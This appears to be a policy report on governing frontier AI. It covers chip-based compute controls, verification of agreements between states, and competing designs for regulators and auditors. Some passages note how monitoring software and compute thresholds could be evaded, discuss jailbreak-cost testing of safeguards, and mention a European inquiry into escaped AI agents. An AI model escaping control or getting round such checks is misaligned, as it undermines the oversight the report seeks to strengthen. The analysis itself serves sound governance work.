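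| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, inspections of data centres, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip counters of operations, proof of training, off-switches |
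| Speculative | Only an idea | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

The study assesses how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, agreements between two states, treaties with many members, and industry self-regulation. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer who breaks the rules, which helps a domestic regulator but does almost nothing for a treaty, because a state can use its own data centres. The mechanisms a treaty needs most are mainly ones that still require research.

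Ansari based the ratings on published work, not a survey of experts, and chose the lower rating when sources disagreed. Secret work may be further along. The ratings also depend on how broadly he defined each mechanism. Location checks, for example, are near-term as software but require research as tamper-resistant hardware.

The second study, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), covers 20 mechanisms that act when somebody uses a model. It rates 15 as currently deployable, including usage records, output filters, and permissions for agents. Here, "currently deployable" means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. The study rates separately whether each mechanism stops a determined opponent.

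For that rating, Ansari considers opponents at three levels of skill in four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and anyone who retrains the model or builds on it. Output filters are adequate against two of these 12 kinds of opponent, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. No mechanism is adequate against a deploying company that has the skills of a state. Ansari's four settings differ slightly from the first study's, combining agreements between states into one and adding cloud platforms and AI marketplaces. None of the 20 mechanisms is a strong lever in all four settings.

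This time a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when one-step differences counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. That is reasonable agreement, but seven mechanisms are too few to show much. The second person also rated only readiness, so the ratings for opponents and settings still depend on one person's judgment.

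### What the law requires in December 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers who uses a chip. Before then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent time on them in another country. A location check would not have detected this, because a chip rented out in Malaysia, for example, is where it is supposed to be.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to a large amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", in one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access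 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would take about five months to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the rule applies to clusters far smaller than those that train frontier models.

It also covers chips already in place. Data centres above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers have to ask who a foreign data centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

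None of this requires a new chip function, but it relies on suppliers and data centres to find out who owns their customers, which a shell company can hide. A customer might also rent 700 chips from each of several providers that don't know about one another. If it used them all for one training run, the data centres might count as linked, but no single provider would see that.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had asked Congress for a new law. The bureau is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

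No US law yet requires location checks, but one is close to passing. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on the latest one. Avellar and Grunewald note that the Act calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. Today's software checks could therefore be enough at first, and inventory monitoring might demand even less.

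Nvidia used to oppose chip tracking, which an industry group that includes it had called untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but has not announced penalties for refusing.

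The service depends on a program that the data centre's operator installs and can disable or remove, which is Rajaraman and colleagues' objection to this kind of monitoring. Nvidia also can't use the service to switch off a missing chip. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Nvidia left out this ability on purpose to avoid fears of a hidden kill switch. Nvidia can still use its commercial power, for instance by refusing further sales.

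### Objections to control through chips

Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to give a model a particular ability, and people can adapt an existing model with less than 1% of the computing power used to train it. Ansari also cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of an ability but rarely prevent it, though they may still limit how widely it is used. A company that copies a powerful model needs chips to run it, and far more to run 100,000 agents than to run ten.

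Chips already in use have no built-in locks, and they will keep working for years. Software can add location checks to some of them, and researchers have demonstrated a simple version on the H100. Older chips also make up a smaller share of computing power as newer ones accumulate. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips sold before a new requirement would make up about 6% of the total four years later.

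Location checks threaten privacy less than records of what people compute, which could expose a company's research or a hospital's patients. A regulator can reduce the privacy risk by collecting only the least revealing information that shows whether somebody broke the rule. For an export rule, a yes-or-no result from the chip may be enough, but it gives investigators little to work with when they suspect something the rule didn't anticipate.

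The power to disable chips from a distance is harder to accept, since a government could use it to win a trade dispute or punish a critic. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and a chip with a renewable licence would extend that power to machines that a foreign hospital or bank has already bought. One idea would require several independent governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details, and expects countries that import chips to reject any design that gives one state control.

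Customers who dislike such conditions can also buy from someone else. China is investing heavily in its own chips, and Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's progress, while lax ones lead to evasion. The United States can slow rival chip makers by restricting the equipment they need, and another bill in the defence package would tighten those restrictions. But the advantage is temporary, and Ansari estimates that control over chip manufacturing might weaken sometime between 2032 and 2036. On-chip mechanisms would take about six to eight years to develop and spread, so work that began in 2026 might not finish until 2032 or later.

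### Checking an agreement between states

If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was complying. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from forbidden computing. They would have to rely on records, the chips' own reports, or outside measurements such as power use, which can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

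A state also has laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive, so Ansari considers a hidden flaw inserted at the factory a more serious threat, since it would affect every chip made there. He thinks chips used for a treaty needn't be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres. Avellar and Grunewald warn that early nuclear inspections concentrated on known facilities, which helped Iraq hide a weapons programme in the late 1980s. Satellite images, heat data and electricity records can help find a large secret data centre, but are much less likely to reveal training that a state has spread across many small sites.

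Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test methods that treaties might need later. Exporters could start now, because a seller can make location checks a condition of sale. Under a treaty, two rival states would have to agree on the landmarks, the keys and the people who run them, and each would worry that the other's inspectors were spies.

### Harms that chip controls cannot reach

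Chip controls work best against harms that require a lot of computing power, such as those from training a dangerous new model or running very many agents. They can't stop somebody from using a downloaded model on a home computer to write phishing emails or make sexual images of children. They also don't make a permitted model reliable or fair. For example, a hospital's chatbot could recommend the wrong dose even if a signed report proved that it was an approved model running on an approved chip with its classifier switched on.

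## Who should set the standards and check compliance?

If a hospital wants a chatbot to recommend doses, somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable, measure the chatbot's actual error rate, and stop its use if that rate is too high. One organisation can do all three jobs, or a law can divide them among several.

In June and July 2026, the heads of the three leading American developers each published a proposal for overseeing frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares each proposal to an existing institution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that decides whether a new aircraft design may carry passengers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.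 Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three want outside tests before release, but they disagree about whether a government should have the final say.

### Public regulators and technical standards

The European Union relies mainly on a public regulator, the AI Office. Its powers don't depend on a company's cooperation, and it doesn't rely on the companies it checks for business. Its weak point is staffing, because people who can test frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them.

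Politics can make this worse. In July the head of CAISI, the American testing centre, resigned after about three months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had already replaced its original choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a skilled team. The institute's experts have got past the safeguards of every system they tested. But it has no legal power to demand access, so it can test only what companies agree to share.

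Regulators usually leave technical detail to standards bodies. In the EU, the Commission asks two of these, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for parts of the AI Act. The law then presumes that a company that follows an accepted standard meets the legal duty it covers. The committees work by consensus, and many of their experts work for companies. ISO, the best-known global standards body, usually takes about three years to produce a standard, which is too slow for jailbreak tests because a three-year-old test would be useless.

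An auditor can use ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's main AI management standard, to check that a company has a process for handling risks, but not that a particular model resists attack.

The EU used a faster process for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code of practice in under a year, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups. The tradeoff is that the code is voluntary.

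### Company self-policing with outside auditors

Under the White House accord, each company sets its own standards and hires its own auditor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to add a shared body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the body could start by early 2027 and operate without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has announced what it could do to a member that broke those standards.

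The companies had first wanted federal oversight. That plan failed when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when auditors depend financially on the companies they check. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and banning them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, though companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

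### An industry-funded body under government supervision

FINRA writes rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses staff and settles disputes. Its members' fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* applies this design to AI. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, these models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter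 and eventually write questions that developers had never seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". In the first year it labelled none, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

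### Competing private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation, in which the government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of wrong doses, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods meet it. Each developer must hire one of these regulators, which compete on price and quality. The government withdraws a regulator's licence if its clients miss the target. Because the target concerns results, regulators can change their methods without waiting for a new law.

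Developers could shop for the most lenient regulator. If each regulator has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, a developer that can try five has a 67% chance of finding at least one that passes it (1 − 0.8⁵). Banks did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis, when they bought credit ratings from agencies of their choice. The government could prevent much of this by assigning regulators to developers or by making every rejection public, though assignment would remove much of the competition between regulators.

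### A licence before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants compulsory third-party tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He would accept testing by either a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, which he calls a "regulatory markets" approach.

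OpenAI's June 2026 proposal doesn't go this far. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the proposed evaluator could not block a release, and that most of the institutions the plan depends on don't exist yet.

Aviation licensing has helped make flying very safe, but the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Licensing can also be slow. Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants to shorten it. If an AI licence took even one year to get, models would be out of date when they reached the public.

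### How the designs compare

The table gives a rough judgment of each design as its advocates describe it.

| Test | Public regulator | Self-policing with auditors | Supervised industry body | Competing regulators | Licence before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Uneven, hard to recruit | High in the company, uneven among auditors | High, if fees pay for it | Could be high | Depends on the testers |
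| Access to models | Legal right | Whatever the contract allows | Voluntary at first | Condition of doing business | No access, no release |
| Independence from those who pay | High | Low | Medium | Low if developers choose | High for an agency |
| Speed of updating | Slow laws, faster codes | Fast | Fast | Fast | Often slow |
| Power to compel | Fines, recall | Very little | None until tests become compulsory | Through the government | Strongest |
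| Small and open-weight developers | Those above a threshold | Only those who join | Those above a threshold | Whoever the law names | Those above a threshold |
| Public challenge | Courts, consultations | Very little | Through the supervising agency | Through the government | Courts |
| Voice for people affected | Through parliament and consultations | None | Only if they get board seats | Through public targets | Through parliament |

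Secrecy can make standards harder for the public to challenge under any of these arrangements. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as covered frontier models, according to The National Law Review's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2026). There are good reasons not to publish a test of hacking skill, but outsiders can't challenge a threshold without knowing what it is. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest agreeing in advance on three levels of disclosure: ratings for the public, detailed findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous abilities for the government.

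The companies give the least attention to the last row of the table. Misra and Mitra (2024) observe in *Navigating AI Safety* that people who live with AI systems have less influence on safety policy than those who build them. Hassabis proposes board seats for independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, but none for patients or workers whom AI might replace. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public-interest groups and set aside money to assess effects on rights such as privacy. They expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear.

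### One requirement under two designs

A rule could require that getting past a chatbot's biology safeguards cost at least $100,000, and testers could check this every three months. Neither the EU nor Hassabis has proposed this exact rule, but either of their designs could include it.

| Step | Public regulator, as in the EU | Supervised industry body, as Hassabis proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | Independent experts put the requirement in a code, and the company's safety framework fills in the details | The body's staff write it, at first in consultation with developers |
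| Measuring | The company and its outside evaluators, though the AI Office can repeat the test | The body's own testers or auditors working with it |
| Seeing the result | The AI Office in full, the public in less detail | The company and the body, plus federal agencies where national security is involved |
| Acting on a failure | The Commission can require a repair, restrict the model or fine the company | The company decides, until passing becomes compulsory |

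Suppose the chatbot passes in January, but by April somebody can get past its safeguards for $40,000. In the EU, the company would probably know first, and might be tempted to explain the result away or hire gentler testers next time. The industry body would find the fault itself, perhaps with an attack the company had never seen. During the voluntary stage, though, the company could choose not to fix it.

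The time a fault stays open depends on the response as well as the tests:

average time exposed = half the interval between tests + time taken to act

If a model is tested every 90 days, a fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. If officials then take five months to act, users are exposed to the fault for about 195 days. An annual test with a ten-day response would do about as well, at 193 days. Five months isn't a pessimistic guess, given the pace of the European inquiry into escaped AI agents. A rule requiring quarterly tests should therefore also set a deadline for repairs and an automatic consequence if the company misses it.

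### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chair Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. In *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, suspects that some calls for restraint come from market leaders who want to protect their position. Lee writes from a country that is trying to catch up.

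The concern is reasonable, because the cost of compliance is partly fixed. If tests and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million spends 5%. Big companies also have more influence over what the rules say. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills in the US failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Legislators may have been sensibly cautious, but the result suits companies that already follow those practices.

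The usual reply to the objection about cost is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposal would cover only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. These exemptions answer most of the objection, but they would miss a small developer with a dangerous specialised model.

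Exemptions don't help a newcomer that reaches the frontier and faces a test written by its rivals. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for shared standards is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations. It publishes its own figures and says in *People must remain in control of the future* that standards should accommodate different technical approaches. Perplexity may be a good measure, but a company with an unusual design shouldn't have to rely on OpenAI's judgment of that. Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't want AI companies to fund the work of defining "safe" or "tested". The companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use.

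Existing law, Ferguson's preferred alternative, also favours large companies, because they can survive a lawsuit that would ruin a start-up. OpenAI argues that without shared standards, the more careful developer bears the burden alone. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable rules.

### Do officials know enough?

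Amodei acknowledges the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. He uses it to explain why Anthropic asked only for transparency in earlier years, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules.

Nguyen and colleagues are less confident about the science. Models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model. They recommend certifying a company's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and stating that early results are provisional. A licence on these terms would give weaker assurance than an aircraft certificate, but it would reflect the evidence more accurately.

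They also want to turn AI evaluation into a profession, with stable careers and scholarships that students repay through public service. Rules on conflicts of interest would stop evaluators from using the job as a step towards working for a developer. These rules need care, because excluding everybody who has ever worked at a frontier company, as happened with CAISI's first choice of director, removes many of the people who understand the models best.

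Government still needs expert officials when private bodies do the work. Those officials have to notice when FINRA labels no brokers or a private regulator passes everybody, and that takes nearly as much knowledge as running the tests.

### Can an auditor fail its own client?

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If the auditor reports a serious failure, it has a 30% chance of being replaced, an expected loss of $3 million. If it hides the failure, it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing $20 million in business, an expected loss of $1 million. The auditor therefore expects to lose $2 million more by reporting the failure than by hiding it.

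A law can reverse this incentive in two ways. If a regulator chooses the auditor and the developer can't dismiss it, the auditor loses nothing by reporting a failure. If public inspectors recheck enough audits to raise the chance of discovery to 20%, hiding a failure costs the auditor $4 million on average. Having the regulator choose the auditor is the stronger remedy because it doesn't depend on guessing the size of the penalty.

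Evaluators depend on companies for access as well as money, since companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may not get access to the next model. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and access, including to unreleased models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

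The law should also avoid discouraging companies from sharing models with testers. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives draft, does this by excluding access given mainly for evaluation from its definition of deployment, so sharing a model with an auditor doesn't by itself count as deploying it.

FINRA addresses the problem of industry money by requiring its board to have more public members than industry members. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this safeguard can weaken over time as the public members develop interests of their own.

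### What happens at the border?

A country's rules can apply to foreign companies that want to sell there. In an editorial carried by the Hindustan Times, The Economist reports that Hassabis expects the rest of the world to sign up if America moves first. Kahn compares this to medicine, where many countries in practice rely on the US drug regulator's decisions.

But this doesn't bind a government that builds a model for its own army and has no interest in American customers. Allies may also hesitate to accept tests by an American body that American companies pay for, so Nguyen and colleagues would give allied governments seats on it from the start.

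Smaller countries could use their combined markets to enforce safety standards. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU admit only models that have passed pre-release tests and independent audits. A company might give up one of these markets, but it is unlikely to give up all of them. The plan works only if the countries agree on the tests and none waives the requirements to get the newest model early.

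At the United Nations in September 2026, countries proposed many arrangements. Britain wanted global principles, Türkiye a convention, and Germany and Singapore compulsory testing and incident reports. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends learning from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards and each country applies them through its own regulator. Countries can restrict airlines from places with poor safety oversight, which gives the standards some force without a global enforcement body.

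In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs essay, Trager (2026) considers a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI unlikely for now. He proposes an international standards body like those in global finance. The Basel Committee agrees on how much capital banks should hold, and its members then write that figure into their own laws. For AI, such a body might agree on how to measure the cost of a jailbreak and leave each country to set its own minimum.

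Common measurements would reduce duplicate tests for companies and let countries use each other's test results. Rivals would also find them easier to accept than common limits. China already has its own AI Safety Governance Framework, which Lee takes as a sign that its government has its own reasons to want controllable AI. Even so, a country could follow every standard in public and break them in a secret laboratory.

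### Which design suits which mechanism?

Traditional standards bodies are well suited to setting the standard for marks on AI-generated content. Every company's detector has to read every other company's marks, so broad agreement matters more than speed. A public regulator can then fine those who leave the marks out.

Safeguards against jailbreaks need tests that change every few months and stay partly secret, which a consensus committee can't provide. A supervised industry body could run such tests well, provided they are compulsory and companies don't fund the work of deciding what counts as a pass. A public regulator with enough skilled testers could also run them, and would be the better choice when there are few companies and the possible harm is enormous.

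Competing private regulators make the most sense for ordinary products, such as the hospital chatbot. There are far too many of these products for one agency to test, and the government can count wrong doses and compare the regulators' results. Competition is a poor way to prevent engineered epidemics, because the government might not learn that a regulator had failed until an epidemic occurred.

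The case for requiring a licence is strongest for releasing a model's weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The requirement should apply only to models that score above a high threshold in ability tests, or it would also stop a university from sharing a harmless model.

Checking claims about unreleased models requires a public authority with a legal right of entry, because a company can use a model internally without anyone's permission. Evaluators embedded in the company can supply the expertise, and the authority can prevent the company from ending their access when it dislikes a finding.

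Chip controls also belong with governments, which already run export controls and would have to negotiate any treaty. Private firms can operate the servers that check a chip's location, but a company that sells chips shouldn't decide whether its own customers have broken the rules.

Self-policing is most useful for mechanisms that are too new for a fixed standard, such as probes for deception. Companies can try different versions and publish what worked, while a rule requiring a particular probe now might keep them all using a method that fails.
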